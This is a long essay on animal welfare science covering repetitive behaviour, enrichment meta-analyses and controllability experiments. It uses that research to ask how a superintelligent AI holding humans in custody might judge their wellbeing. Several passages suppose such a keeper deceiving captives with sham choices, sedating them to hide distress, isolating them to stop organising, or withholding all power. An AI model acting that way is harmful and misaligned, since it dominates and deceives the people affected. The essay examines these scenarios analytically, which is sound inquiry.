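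Other methods do produce totals. Welfare Quality, a European scheme for assessing farm animals, uses a formula designed to keep good results on some measures from offsetting bad results on others. In the Benchmark method, which Hampton's co-author Peter Sandøe helped to develop, experts weigh the domains against one another. These methods also rely on value judgements, but anyone can inspect and dispute those judgements. People could also make the judgement themselves. For example, the farmer could say whether she would trade places.

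### Meaning, status and political voice

Rault and colleagues note that accounts of human flourishing typically include positive emotions, engagement, good relationships, resilience, life satisfaction, and meaning and purpose or a sense of achievement. Relationships and engagement fit under behavioural interactions in the Five Domains model, but life satisfaction and meaning have no obvious place in it.

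Littlewood and colleagues explain part of this omission in their 2023 paper. They use a scale of agency by the animal behaviour researcher Marek Špinka, which runs from passive reactions to action that meets immediate needs, then learning for future use, and finally "aspirational agency", which involves planning and long-term goals. The behavioural domain covers learning for future use but leaves out aspirational agency, because the evidence suggests that it is less prominent in other animals. They do raise the possibility of including planning in future versions.

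This is a large omission for people, because raising a family, writing a novel and campaigning to change a law all depend on long-term plans. The responsive reserve could keep its high grade for daily life even if the keeper routinely cancelled projects that took longer than a year.

Mellor and colleagues present the Five Domains model as a way to organise assessments, not as a definition of good welfare, and they tell users to add or remove feelings for each species. A human version could include humiliation, futility and the feeling that nobody needs one's work. Assessments would then count a loss of status or meaning whenever people felt it.

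A loss that people did not feel would be harder to include in the model. Vonnegut's captive couple, for example, are happy with their sham investments. By the 2026 standard they have no genuine choice, because their decisions have no real consequences. But the same paper measures success by the captive's experience, and theirs is good. These two standards rarely conflict for zoo animals, since few zoos could maintain such a deception. A superintelligence probably could, and anyone applying the model would then have to decide whether real control matters or only the experience of it.

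Political voice raises a similar problem. The 2026 provisions come closest to covering it where they call for predictable human interactions that an animal "can influence or avoid". Someone on the responsive reserve could send the keeper away, but only because the keeper had agreed to go. Her feelings don't show whether the keeper had to obey her, which is a question about domination.

Some definitions of welfare would take more account of politics. The biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins proposed that animals have good welfare if they are healthy and "have what they want". By that standard, people who wanted a say in how their keeper governed them but had none would be faring badly in at least one respect, even if they were cheerful. But a keeper could meet the standard by raising children who never wanted a say.

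## Whether repetitive behaviour shows suffering

Assessors who infer an animal's feelings from its behaviour usually look for pacing, rocking and other repetition. Such behaviour is easy to see, common in captivity and rare in the wild. The claim that captivity distresses animals even with good care depends on this behaviour more than on any other sign. *Can't stop, won't stop* (Mason and Latham, 2004) estimated that more than 85 million farm, laboratory and zoo animals behave this way.

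Scientists disagree about whether repetitive behaviour shows suffering. Hediger, who defended good zoo enclosures, called it "a sure sign of wrong treatment". Marian Stamp Dawkins wrote in 2021 that some animals repeat movements as a way of coping, and that this is no more a sign of poor welfare than a dog chasing a ball on a beach. In *Assessing the Validity of Abnormal Repetitive Behaviours* (2025), Mason and Kitchenham quote both and mostly agree with Hediger, though with many qualifications. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Georgia Mason also ran the experiments with weighted doors for mink and is an author of much of the other research on the subject, so the conclusions depend heavily on one group's judgement.

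### The main forms

Pacing is typical of carnivores, and a tiger may wear a track along the edge of its enclosure. Elephants sway from side to side. Sows in narrow stalls bite the bars, or chew on nothing until their saliva froths. Parrots pluck out their feathers, sometimes until they can no longer fly or keep warm. Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and colleagues (2021), in *Nature calls*, estimate that 10–15% of pet parrots damage their feathers, with large differences between species.

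Observers need a rule for distinguishing repetitive behaviour from ordinary movement. In *Effects of Ambient Environmental Factors on the Stereotypic Behaviors of Giant Pandas*, Liu, Duan and Wang (2017) counted a panda as pacing only if it had travelled the same route at least three times. Plucking is less uniform than pacing, and not everyone calls it stereotypic. Mason and Kitchenham therefore use the wider term "abnormal repetitive behaviour" for all of these.

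### Why captives repeat themselves

One explanation is that the animal keeps starting something it cannot finish. A gerbil without a burrow digs in the corners of its cage. A hen without a nest box paces before she lays. Piglets weaned too early rub their snouts against other piglets' bellies, much as they would massage a sow's udder, and the earlier they are weaned, the more they do it. In the wild, the animal would stop when it had a burrow, a nest or milk, but in captivity it never gets that far, so it begins again, and after many repetitions the movements become a fixed routine. Some repetition may instead come from attempts to escape.

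If frustration causes repetitive behaviour, more frustration should produce more of it, and in several experiments it has. Mason and Kitchenham describe hens that paced more the less they were fed and the longer the short rations lasted.

Another explanation is that repetition makes the animal feel better. Mason and Latham describe two ways this could happen. In "do-it-yourself enrichment", the movement supplies something the animal lacks. Calves taken early from their mothers suck on objects, and those that suck more tend to have lower heart rates and rest more. In "mantra effects", the repetition itself is calming, as chanting or prayer can be for people.

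The best-known evidence for a soothing effect comes from horses that crib-bite, gripping a fence or manger with their teeth and pulling back. McBride and Cuddeford (2001), in *The putative welfare-reducing effects of preventing equine stereotypic behaviour*, gave horses naloxone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids. Crib-biting fell by 84%, which suggests that it had been giving the horses a small opioid reward. Weaving, a side-to-side swaying of the head and neck, did not fall. But the crib-biters also rested more on the drug, so it may have just made them drowsy, and the researchers did not measure resting in the other horses.

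Some people who compulsively pull out their hair similarly describe relief, and some autistic people find repetitive movement calming. Mason and Kitchenham conclude that repetition can help animals cope, but only partially. This also seems the right reply to Dawkins's comparison with a dog enjoying a ball, since the dog doesn't need to be unhappy to enjoy it, but behaviour that relieves distress is usually a sign that the animal was distressed.

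The remaining explanation is that growing up in a barren cage may change how certain brain circuits develop. These circuits connect the cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and help an animal choose an action and stop it when it is no longer useful. The change would make it hard for the animal to stop, which psychologists call perseveration.

In 2002, Joseph Garner and Georgia Mason published a test of the idea on caged bank voles. They trained the voles to respond for food and then stopped supplying it. The voles that showed the most stereotypic behaviour in their cages took longest to stop responding. A year later, with a third colleague, they reported a similar link in caged songbirds. These results suggest that pacing can be one symptom of a general difficulty with stopping, and that an animal might keep pacing after it had stopped wanting anything. But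 they are correlations, so they don't show that the cage caused the difficulty, and some of the animals may have been worse at stopping to begin with.

Frustration and perseveration can together cause repetitive behaviour. *Frustration and perseveration in stereotypic captive animals* (Latham and Mason, 2010) examines animals moved from enriched cages to barren ones. These animals have lost what they were used to, so they must be frustrated. Some become even more stereotypic than animals that have always lived in barren cages. Others hardly develop the behaviour, perhaps because a good upbringing left their brains too normal to keep it up. If so, the animals in barren cages that show the least repetitive behaviour could include some of the most frustrated.

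### Poor places and unhappy individuals

Mason and Latham (2004) surveyed how well stereotypic behaviour agreed with other measures of welfare. About 68% of the situations that caused or increased the behaviour also lowered welfare. Among individuals living in the same situation, however, the relationship tended to reverse. About 60% of the accounts linked more stereotypic behaviour with better welfare, and only about 20% linked it with worse.

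Both results can hold because a barren stall may distress every sow in the row, while the sow that chews the bars may get some relief that her quiet neighbour does not. In the same way, a street full of umbrellas is good evidence of rain, but the people holding them are drier than the people without. Mason and Latham warn that in a poor environment, the animals that show little or no stereotypic behaviour could well be the worst off.

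These percentages are shares of published findings, not the odds for any particular animal. In a sizeable minority of cases, the behaviour rose without welfare falling, or the more stereotypic individuals were doing worse. But the general pattern fits what is known of the causes, because individuals differ in how active they are, how they respond to stress and which genes they carry. Mason and Kitchenham describe two strains of laboratory mouse that lost the same amount of weight on short rations. One strain started climbing repetitively on the cage lid, and the other hardly did. This difference doesn't show that the second strain minded hunger less.

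Mason (1991) argued in *Stereotypies and Suffering* that the amount of stereotypic behaviour would match the amount of suffering only if differences in motivation alone explained why some individuals do it more than others. Mason and Kitchenham now advise against using the behaviour to compare individuals, strains or species. On that advice, the zoo chimpanzee studies can't be used to rank the animals from happiest to unhappiest by how often they rocked or plucked their hair.

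Their 2025 review reaches a firmer conclusion than the 2004 survey about using repetitive behaviour to compare conditions. They checked the behaviour against several kinds of evidence, including whether people who show it report low mood, whether it increases when animals face things they avoid, and whether drugs for anxiety or depression reduce it. They conclude that if a form of housing or care makes animals prone to repetitive behaviour, we can reliably infer that it makes them feel bad. The review wasn't systematic. It grew out of a collection of papers that Mason began in 1988, which covers mink, elephants, mice and rhesus monkeys well but has little on farm animals. They therefore offer their conclusions as hypotheses for others to test.

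### False alarms

Even in an animal prone to pacing, a bout of it is a poor guide to how the animal feels at that moment. Many zoo and farm animals pace or sway just before a meal, which is presumably one of the better parts of their day. Hungry sows do more repetitive chewing after a surprise extra meal. People prone to repetitive movements often make them when excited or concentrating.

Repetitive behaviour can also increase because animals are more active overall. In one mink experiment, simple toys seemed to increase pacing, but the mink with toys moved about more in general, and the difference in pacing disappeared when the researchers corrected for that.

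Liu and colleagues' study of seven pandas at Beijing Zoo, which they watched for more than 522 hours, may be another example. The pandas showed more stereotypic behaviour in their outdoor enclosures, which had grass and trees and covered 450 to 950 square metres, than in concrete indoor ones of 50 to 120 square metres. Liu and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may be a way of coping with an unpleasant environment and not simply a sign of poor welfare. But they did not report how active the pandas were overall, and the zoo delayed the afternoon feed until the observers had finished, so some of the pandas may have been waiting for food. They also treated each hour of observation as independent, although all the hours came from the same seven animals. The result is a good reason not to judge an enclosure by stereotypic behaviour alone, but weak evidence that the pandas disliked the outdoor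 enclosures.

### What a calm animal proves

Repetitive behaviour is a fairly specific test for poor living conditions, but not a very sensitive one. It is fairly uncommon in animals kept in good conditions, but many animals kept in poor conditions don't show it.

Suppose 60% of animals in poor enclosures pace, compared with 5% in good ones. A zoo inspector doesn't know which enclosures are poor. How much she learns from watching an animal depends on how common poor enclosures are.

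| Animals in poor and good enclosures | Of the pacing animals, how many are in poor enclosures | Of the calm animals, how many are in poor enclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 poor, 180 good | 12 of 21 (57%) | 8 of 179 (4%) |
| 100 poor, 100 good | 60 of 65 (92%) | 40 of 135 (30%) |
| 180 poor, 20 good | 108 of 109 (99%) | 72 of 91 (79%) |

If poor and good enclosures are equally common, an animal that paces almost certainly lives in a poor one, but so do three in ten calm animals. If most enclosures are poor, most calm animals live in poor ones too, so seeing calm animals should do little to reassure someone who already has strong reasons to think that a kind of captivity is harmful. If poor enclosures are rare, nearly half of the animals that pace live in good ones.

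Real figures for sensitivity vary, and one comes from people. In the Romanian orphanages of the Ceaușescu era, where staff left many children in their cots with little affection and sometimes too little food, 50–80% of the children rocked back and forth or from foot to foot. Mason and Kitchenham report that the substantial minority who did not develop such behaviour were no less anxious and no healthier than those who did. The rocking was a good reason to worry about the orphanages, but its absence in a child did not show that the child was coping.

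### Boredom and giving up

Some animals that show little repetitive behaviour have given up. In Martin Seligman's experiments in the 1960s, dogs that received electric shocks at first cried and tried to escape. When they could not, they became quiet and passive, and the researchers reported no repetitive behaviour. In another experiment, researchers shut mink for an hour a day in a tiny cage that mink avoid if they can. The animals' repetitive behaviour fell to very low levels, while their inactivity rose sharply. In a 1980s study, children with abusive or indifferent, depressed parents showed more repetitive behaviour than other children. Children with neglectful parents did not, but were unhappy and apathetic.

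An inactive animal may also be resting, or bored because it has nothing to do. Rebecca Meagher and Georgia Mason tried to separate these possibilities in an experiment published in 2012. They reasoned that a bored animal should be more interested than usual in almost anything, even things it would normally avoid. An apathetic animal should be less interested in everything. An animal that had lost its capacity for pleasure, as depressed people often do, should be less interested in things it would normally enjoy.

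They compared 16 mink in ordinary bare cages with 13 in larger cages with plenty to do. They presented each mink with ten stimuli, some attractive (such as an object it could chase), some unpleasant (such as a puff of air) and some neutral (such as a candle). They measured how quickly the mink touched each one and how much attention it paid.

The mink from bare cages reached every kind of stimulus faster, including the unpleasant ones. They also ate more treats, although they were not short of food. Bored animals would be expected to behave this way, and apathetic ones to do the opposite. The mink that spent more time lying awake also tended to explore more on some measures, but the mink that paced more did not. So lying awake was a better sign of boredom than pacing in these mink.

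The experiment involved 29 animals, all mink. Boredom is probably largely a desire for stimulation after having had too little, so the results would still suggest boredom even if the mink in the better cages were less curious only because they were used to having interesting things around. The measurements cannot show how unpleasant the bored mink found their boredom.

Charlotte Burn, an animal welfare scientist at the Royal Veterinary College in Britain, argues that boredom could be quite unpleasant. In her 2017 article "Bestial boredom", she writes that many animals can be bored and that scientists have neglected the subject, partly because it sounds trivial. She describes boredom as an unpleasant response to monotony that pushes an animal to look for something else to do. A bored animal may alternate between drowsiness and restlessness, so it can look lazy one moment and agitated the next.

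People dislike having nothing to do. In a 2014 study, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues left volunteers alone for 15 minutes with only their thoughts and a button that gave an electric shock. All the volunteers had already felt the shock and said they would pay to avoid it. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women pressed the button anyway.

These volunteers were free to leave soon afterwards. It is harder to study how a lifetime of monotony feels, or whether boredom eventually turns into apathy, and the mink experiment doesn't help with either question. It does suggest that offering captives something new and seeing how they respond is a better test than watching for visible distress.

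### After rescue

Some animals keep repeating the same movements for years after moving to much better conditions. This makes the behaviour weaker evidence about how they are kept now, and researchers disagree about what it shows instead.

*The Lasting Impact of Social Isolation* (Chen, Pipolo and colleagues, 2024) gives the histories of the three previously isolated chimpanzees that did most of the abnormal behaviour at the Spanish sanctuary. Coco, rescued at 18, was still poking herself with sticks 11 years later. Victor, rescued at 24, still scratched and poked himself after 17 years.

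Among the previously isolated chimpanzees, each additional year of age at rescue was associated with abnormal behaviour in about 0.18 percentage points more observations. Age at rescue made no difference among those that had lived with other chimpanzees, but this result depends mostly on Marco and Tom, the only two of them older than five at rescue. Marco was 17 and Tom was 26, and both showed almost no abnormal behaviour. Company may have protected them, but two animals are too few to be confident of that.

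*Stereotypical Behaviors in Chimpanzees Rescued from the African Bushmeat and Pet Trade* (Lopresti-Goodman, Kameka and Dube, 2012) describes two chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Kenya. Poco had spent years alone at a service station in Burundi, in a hanging cage too small for him to lie down. Safari had lived in a small, dark cage behind a hotel. More than twenty years after their rescue, both lived on 98 acres with a large group of other chimpanzees, but still poked their skin with sticks and sharp thorns.

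An animal may feel fine now but continue the behaviour because it has become a habit or because early deprivation has permanently changed its brain. *Stereotypies and other abnormal behavior in welfare assessment* (2024) concludes that behaviour an animal has performed for a long time is probably no longer a response to its current environment. Mason and Latham likewise warn keepers not to conclude that an improvement has failed just because stereotypic behaviour continues at first.

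Poco and Safari, however, still seem distressed. Their caregivers say that sudden noises startle them both and that the sight of a uniform or anything like a gun upsets them. Even a broom upsets Safari, and when something frightens him, he sometimes clasps himself and rocks. The researchers picked the two from the chimpanzees whose behaviour the caregivers considered most abnormal, so they are not typical. But their cases show that behaviour can persist because the distress has persisted, even when the conditions that caused it are long gone.

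*Ethological scars?* (Mason, Coleman and McCowan 2026) supports a broader version of this idea. Based on work with laboratory rhesus monkeys, it proposes that repetitive behaviour may reflect the number and severity of bad experiences over an animal's whole life, including the present. On this view, pacing by a monkey in a good enclosure is evidence of a hard life, but a keeper would need to know the monkey's history to tell how much of the hardship was recent. The question mark in the title seems appropriate, since the idea is still a proposal.

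Children from the Romanian orphanages provide some grounds for hope. Some still rocked, banged their heads or behaved in similar ways after adoption, and this was more common among those who had spent longer in the institution. But the behaviour became less common the longer they lived with their new families, and often stopped altogether.

### The human equivalent

The closest human equivalents come from confinement. Pacing is common in prisons and increases with time spent in jail. Some prisoners fold their clothes over and over. In a study of former prisoners of war, most reported that after four weeks of solitary confinement they had paced, exercised repetitively or performed rituals. Not all did, particularly early in their captivity.

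Some of this may not be a problem. A prisoner who does hundreds of press-ups a day may be looking after himself as well as he can, which is roughly what "do-it-yourself enrichment" means, though his exercise would still be evidence that he has too little else to do. Prisons also differ from the better forms of AI custody because they combine boredom with fear, loss of privacy and separation from family. People in a large, comfortable reserve might never pace.

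If humans kept by a superintelligence showed no repetitive behaviour, that would be weak evidence about how they felt, because most human distress takes other forms. Mason and Kitchenham cite estimates that about 70% of people experience at least one traumatic event in their lives, while only 1% to 4% develop each of the main disorders that involve compulsive rituals, hair-pulling or skin-picking. Depression is more common, at around 5.7% of adults worldwide, and a depressed person may mostly stay in bed. People can also hide what they feel. So visible repetition is probably an even less sensitive sign of suffering in humans than in caged animals.

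An AI keeper that looked only for visible distress could therefore make the inspector's mistake on a large scale. It might see a settlement where nobody paced, shouted or hurt themselves, and conclude that its care was good. But if its captives had been miserable for a long time, some would have gone quiet. This scenario assumes that a superintelligence would rely on such a crude measure. One that cared about its captives would presumably know this literature, ask people how they were, and track their sleep and health.

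A keeper whose success depends on reducing repetitive behaviour is more worrying, because the behaviour is much easier to remove than its cause. Some horse owners fit collars that make crib-biting uncomfortable, and some pay surgeons to cut the muscles and nerves the horse uses for it. Mason and Latham say that people should reduce stereotypic behaviour only by tackling the motivation behind it, which the surgery leaves unchanged. Drugs for anxiety and depression can reduce repetitive behaviour in some people, sometimes by making them feel better. A keeper that cared only about how its captives looked could get a similar reduction by sedating them.

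A superintelligence could adapt the mink experiment to test whether the people it kept were bored. It could offer them something new but unappealing, such as a dull lecture or an unpleasant job, and see how many took part. High turnout would suggest boredom, but low turnout would be harder to interpret, because contented people and people who had given up would both stay at home.

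## How much enrichment can repair

A keeper that wanted to remove the cause of repetitive behaviour, and not only the behaviour itself, would have to change how its captives live. Zoos and laboratories have tried to do this for about fifty years through environmental enrichment. Good care may be enough if enrichment can make a captive life a good one, but if enrichment only ever improves that life without making it good, some of the harm probably comes from captivity itself.

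### What keepers add

Duncan and Pillay (2025), in *A Metric-Based, Meta-Analytic Appraisal of Environmental Enrichment Efficacy in Captive Primates*, sort enrichment into a dozen categories. Most of what keepers do falls under five headings:

- Food that animals have to work for includes hidden food, whole fruit and devices that release food slowly. Many wild animals spend most of their day finding and processing food, so a bowl leaves them with hours to fill.
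- Structures include trees, platforms, burrows and nests. They give animals somewhere to climb, sleep, keep warm or hide from visitors.
- Novelty includes new objects, smells, sounds and pictures, which may relieve monotony.
- Cognitive tasks include puzzles and games on a screen. They suit animals that solve problems in the wild, and training sessions with a keeper may help for a similar reason.
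- Companions groom, play and quarrel, so they keep changing in a way that a toy does not. They may also calm an animal that something has frightened.

Enrichment can fail if an animal empties a food puzzle in minutes, loses interest in a toy or is bullied by a companion. SEFARI (2025), a group of Scottish research institutes, warns in a policy brief that farm animals may never use the enrichment farmers provide, or stop using it after a time.

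Enrichment can also resemble a species' habitat without supplying what the animals need from it. *Predictors of psychological stress and behavioural diversity among captive red panda* (Khan, Lea and colleagues, 2022) reports observations of 26 red pandas at three Indian zoos. Wild red pandas live among fallen logs, but the four animals with the most stereotypic behaviour were in small enclosures with plenty of logs and no trees. Across all 26, pandas with more trees and nests showed less stereotypic behaviour.

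### What the zoo trials found

*Meta-analytic review of the effects of enrichment on stereotypic behavior* (Shyne, 2006), one of two reviews that pooled the early zoo trials, combined 54 studies of zoo mammals, which gave 63 results. In 57 (90%), the animals showed less stereotypic behaviour with enrichment than without it. The average effect was a correlation of 0.46, which is medium to large by the usual conventions. A correlation of 0 would mean that enrichment made no difference, and 1 that it accounted for all the variation in the behaviour.

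*Scientific approaches to enrichment and stereotypies in zoo animals* (Swaisgood and Shepherdson, 2005) found that enrichment produced a statistically significant reduction in stereotypies only about 53% of the time. This is compatible with Shyne's 90%, which includes every result that went in the right direction, however small or uncertain. If enrichment did nothing, roughly half of the results would go in the right direction by luck and only a few per cent would show a significant reduction, so both reviews are good evidence that enrichment helps. In nearly half the cases in the 2005 review, though, either the benefit was small or there were too few animals to detect it.

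Both figures describe reductions, so a bear that still paces for two hours a day, down from three, counts as a success. Stereotypic behaviour seems to disappear completely much less often, at least across a whole group. Khan and colleagues' 26 red pandas spent only about 2% of their time on it, which the researchers took to mean that they were not seriously stressed, but 24 of them did some. *Why and how should we use environmental enrichment to tackle stereotypic behavior?* argues that zoos should have "zero tolerance" for such behaviour, but few zoos would meet that standard.

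### Which kinds help primates most

Duncan and Pillay's review of primates is newer and covers more than stereotypic behaviour. They found 172 articles describing 248 enrichment trials in 55 species. They scored each reported outcome 1 if the animals did significantly better, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores for each trial. For example, a trial where abnormal behaviour fell, social contact rose, activity stayed the same and aggression rose would score (1 + 1 + 0 − 1) ÷ 4, or 0.25.

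The mean score was 0.22. Roughly speaking, improvements outnumbered deteriorations by 22 in every 100 outcomes. The scores differed between kinds of enrichment:

| Kind of enrichment | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Training sessions with a person | 0.35 |
| Cognitive tasks | 0.31 |
| Food that takes effort or is new | 0.30 |
| Changes to the enclosure | 0.26 |
| Pictures and video | 0.25 |
| Companions | 0.21 |
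| Smells | 0.11 |
| Objects | 0.09 |
| Sounds | 0.02 |
| Other contact with people | −0.11 |

Duncan and Pillay suggest that the more successful kinds of enrichment give animals some choice and control, or matter more to them. A recording of a rainforest, for example, has no consequences for a gorilla. But the differences between kinds were barely significant in one of their two statistical models and not significant in the other. The negative overall score for contact with people comes from three studies, two of which had positive scores.

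Companions score low partly because of how the trials are scored. A monkey that lives alone cannot fight with anyone, so giving it a companion will probably increase aggression, which takes a point off the trial's score. Companions may also help some animals more than the average suggests, because the same change can have opposite effects in different species. In one experiment that Duncan and Pillay describe, the same feeding devices reduced stereotypic behaviour in brown lemurs and increased it in Mona monkeys.

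### Why the results probably flatter enrichment

Duncan and Pillay think their own score is probably too high because researchers are more likely to publish a trial that worked. They report that 68% of the studies concluded that enrichment had helped, 8% that it had made little difference and none that it had done harm. But they also found three case reports of primates that vets had to put down after swallowed enrichment materials blocked or perforated their intestines.

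Shyne calculated that it would take 1,726 unpublished studies with an average effect of zero to cancel her result, so it is very unlikely that enrichment has no effect. But far fewer missing studies could reduce her estimate of the effect's size. Fewer than 1,726 would also be enough to cancel the result if, on average, they found that enrichment made things worse.

Short trials have a similar bias. Chimpanzees quickly lose interest in new objects, and captive cats sometimes stop responding to a new smell within hours. A trial that ends after a week may measure only the animals' interest in something new. In more than half of the primate trials, the animals had the enrichment for over three days at a stretch, but three days is a very short minimum for animals that may live for decades.

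Small samples can distort the evidence in either direction. With four animals, a researcher can easily miss a real benefit, which lowers both Swaisgood and Shepherdson's 53% and Duncan and Pillay's score. But a small trial that does reach significance tends to exaggerate the benefit, because only a large difference would have been significant. Swaisgood and Shepherdson recommend trials across several zoos, and repeated periods with and without the enrichment, which would help to show whether an improvement was real or due to chance.

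### Rodents in better cages

Unlike most zoos, laboratories can provide thousands of animals of known age in nearly identical cages. A conventional cage for mice or rats is about the size of a shoebox and contains food, water and bedding. In *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents*, Cait, Cait and colleagues (2022) combined 214 studies of 6,495 animals to compare these cages with ones that also had things such as running wheels, nesting material or objects to gnaw and explore.

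At any given time, animals in conventional cages had a 48% higher risk of dying (95% confidence interval 25% to 74%). Their median survival was only about 9% shorter, because the risk of death climbs so steeply in old age that even a large increase in risk shortens life modestly. For a mouse that would otherwise live two years, that is about two months. Cait and colleagues point out that this difference is larger than the gain from resveratrol or metformin, two of the best-known drugs for extending rodents' lives.

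Conventional housing also made five diseases worse in animals in which researchers had induced them. Cait and colleagues measured the difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individuals normally vary:

| Induced disease | How much worse in conventional cages (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.71 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.72 |
| Stroke | 0.87 |
| Signs of anxiety | 0.91 |
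| Signs of depression | 1.24 |

After correction for publication bias, the average difference was 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical animal in a conventional cage was sicker than about 77% of the animals in better cages.

Poor research methods are unlikely to account for these results. Only about a third of the studies reported that the person assessing the animals did not know how they were housed, but Cait and colleagues argue that the bias this can cause is usually too small to explain such large differences. Many of the studies also treated animals in the same cage as independent, which makes results look more certain than they are. When Cait and colleagues repeated the analysis without giving those studies extra weight, the difference in mortality was slightly larger.

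It is less clear why the animals fell ill. Cait and colleagues conclude that conventional cages cause enough distress to damage health, as chronic stress does in people. But in about half of the disease studies they could classify, the only enrichment was a running wheel. Exercise makes rodents leaner and fitter, and would probably lengthen their lives even if it did nothing for their mood. Nesting material also keeps mice warm. The effects on anxiety and depression are more direct evidence for the distress explanation than the effects on survival are.

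Laboratory rodents have constant food, no predators and people checking on their health, so the results show that these are not enough even to keep an animal in good physical condition. The same could be true of humans in idle confinement, even with a gym, if they had no reason to use it.

### Monkeys without company

For a social species, companionship is probably the most important thing a cage can lack. *Stereotypic and self-injurious behavior in rhesus macaques* (Lutz, Well and Novak, 2003) reports a survey of 362 rhesus monkeys that lived alone in cages at a primate research centre in New England. Of these, 321 (89%) showed at least one abnormal behaviour, most commonly pacing. The affected animals showed 2.3 kinds on average, and as many as eight.

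Some monkeys also hurt themselves. *Self-injurious behavior in rhesus monkeys* (Novak, 2003) reports that 14% of the individually housed monkeys in its study population, most of them male, had a veterinary record of self-inflicted wounds. Such wounds were infrequent, but according to *A Rhesus Monkey Model of Non-suicidal Self-Injury*, affected monkeys at one facility bit themselves every day, usually only scratching the skin.

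Every monkey in Lutz and colleagues' survey lived alone, so it cannot show how much of this came from isolation. Small, bare cages, blood sampling and experiments may also have contributed. But Rommeck and colleagues list individual housing and a long time spent in it among the known risk factors for stereotypic behaviour, along with frequent blood sampling. Staff may separate monkeys because they are aggressive or already behave abnormally, which would explain some of the association with individual housing, but probably not the effect of time spent in it.

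In Duncan and Pillay's review, primates that lived alone gained more from enrichment (mean score 0.30) than primates in groups (0.18). They suggest that company protects animals from stress, which leaves those in groups with less to gain from enrichment. If so, puzzles and toys partly make up for a lack of company.

Company may come too late to undo the damage. *Long-Term Evaluation of Abnormal Behavior in Adult Ex-laboratory Chimpanzees* followed 18 chimpanzees after their keepers had moved them into groups. They showed abnormal behaviour as often in 2005 as in 2003, and in one of the groups it increased during the first year. All three observation periods came after the move, so the chimpanzees may have improved at first and then stopped.

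A keeper with many humans in its care could easily let them live together, so AI custody need not resemble a laboratory in this respect. The monkey evidence would matter more if the keeper isolated people, perhaps to study them or to stop them from organising. It is also a reason to be cautious about replacing human company with the keeper's own. Nobody knows whether a lifetime of an AI's company would meet the same need, even if the AI were more attentive than any person.

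### Elephants at Whipsnade

Most enrichment trials change one thing for a few weeks. At Whipsnade, a 600-acre zoo north of London, ZSL changed almost everything about the care of its Asian elephants over about a decade. It built a new elephant house with a deep sand floor, hung hay in raised nets and on timers, and gave the elephants grass paddocks in summer. A 2008 report on 77 elephants in 13 British zoos had found a great deal of stereotypic behaviour, obesity and conflict between animals, and the government then gave zoos ten years to show that they could do better.

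For *Longitudinal Improvements in Zoo-Housed Elephant Welfare* (2020), Finch, Sach and colleagues observed the eight Whipsnade elephants between August 2018 and February 2019, for 213 hours by day and 4,656 hours on night-time cameras. Three showed no stereotypic behaviour. The other five showed significantly less than the 2008 average for Asian elephants in Britain. The adult females spent 70% of the day feeding and the adult male 81%, compared with 45% in the 2008 report. Wild elephants spend up to 67% of their time feeding.

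These results are encouraging, but Finch and colleagues compared Whipsnade's elephants with the national average and not with their own earlier behaviour, even though all the adults were in the 2008 report. If the elephants were already doing better than average in 2008, the improvement was smaller than it looks. Finch and colleagues also worked for ZSL. And because the zoo changed so many things, the study cannot show whether the sand, the hay nets or something else made the difference.

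They write that better care may reduce stereotypic behaviour in elephants with complicated histories but will never remove it completely. They expect it to prevent or greatly reduce the behaviour in younger animals. However, one of the five elephants that still showed it was a male born in 2014, whose mother had died and who had received a good deal of new care at the zoo. Two of the older females got on so badly that the zoo had to keep the herd in two groups, a problem that more hay or sand would not fix.

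### Whether anyone has tried hard enough

An optimist can fairly reply that none of this shows the limits of enrichment, because no zoo has come close to the best possible version. Cait and colleagues object to calling the better cages in their own analysis "enriched", because those cages were merely less poor. According to *Bored at home?*, a review of research on laboratory rats and mice, some of what researchers called enriched housing 25 years ago, such as a cage with a cardboard tube, now only meets basic recommendations. Even Finch and colleagues list things that Whipsnade's elephants still lacked, including access to the outdoors at all hours, more grazing in winter and better facilities for males to socialise.

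No result could refute the reply, because someone can always imagine a better enclosure. To make it testable, the optimist has to predict that as care improves, signs of poor welfare will keep falling until they are no more common than in animals living free. Someone who thinks captivity itself does harm should predict that they will fall at first and then level off above that rate.

Existing research gives little evidence about which view is right. If enrichment were already close to its limit, it should do less for animals whose housing was good to begin with. Duncan and Pillay found no such difference between primates from barren and enriched housing. That slightly favours the optimist, but they counted an enclosure as enriched if it had anything beyond food, water and barriers, so most of the "enriched" housing may have been fairly poor. Cait and colleagues found that rodents with several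 additions to their cages did no better than those with one or two. They think the most likely reason is that the studies described the cages too poorly to reveal a difference.

A better test would compare several levels of care, from a standard enclosure to the most generous one anyone could build, much as researchers have compared pigs given increasing amounts of straw. The animals would have to be born into their conditions, because otherwise any remaining pacing might be left over from earlier ones. Researchers would need to follow them to old age and measure illness, boredom and willingness to leave as well as repetitive behaviour. They would also need a comparison group that lives free but is protected from hunger and predators, since wild animals suffer from both.

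Such an experiment would take a few years with mice but decades with chimpanzees or elephants. A levelling-off among mice would not show where the limit lies for animals with more complicated lives.

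## Whether control matters apart from provision

Duncan and Pillay suspect that enrichment helps captive primates most when it gives them some choice and control. Most enrichment trials can't test this, because enrichment such as a puzzle feeder gives a monkey food, a task and control over its food at the same time. Whether control matters in itself is important for AI custody, since a superintelligent keeper could give its captives almost anything and still keep all the power. If animals value control only as a way of getting what they need, a keeper that met their needs could withhold control without making them worse off.

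### Same shocks, different lever

Psychologists separate control from provision with a yoked experiment, in which two animals experience the same events but only one can affect them. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the version that made the method famous, which Seligman and Maier published in 1967. Some dogs could end each of a series of electric shocks by pressing a panel. The experimenters paired each of them with a second dog, whose shocks started and stopped at the same times regardless of what the second dog did. A third group received no shocks.

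All the dogs then went into a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Each group had eight dogs, and each dog had ten attempts.

| What the dogs had been through | Average failures in ten attempts | Dogs that failed at least nine times |
|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| Shocks they could stop | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| The same shocks, which only a partner could stop | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

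Shocks that the dogs could stop raised the average number of failures by only 0.38. Having no control over the same shocks raised it by another 4.62. Eight dogs is a small group, but researchers have since found the same pattern many times in male rats.

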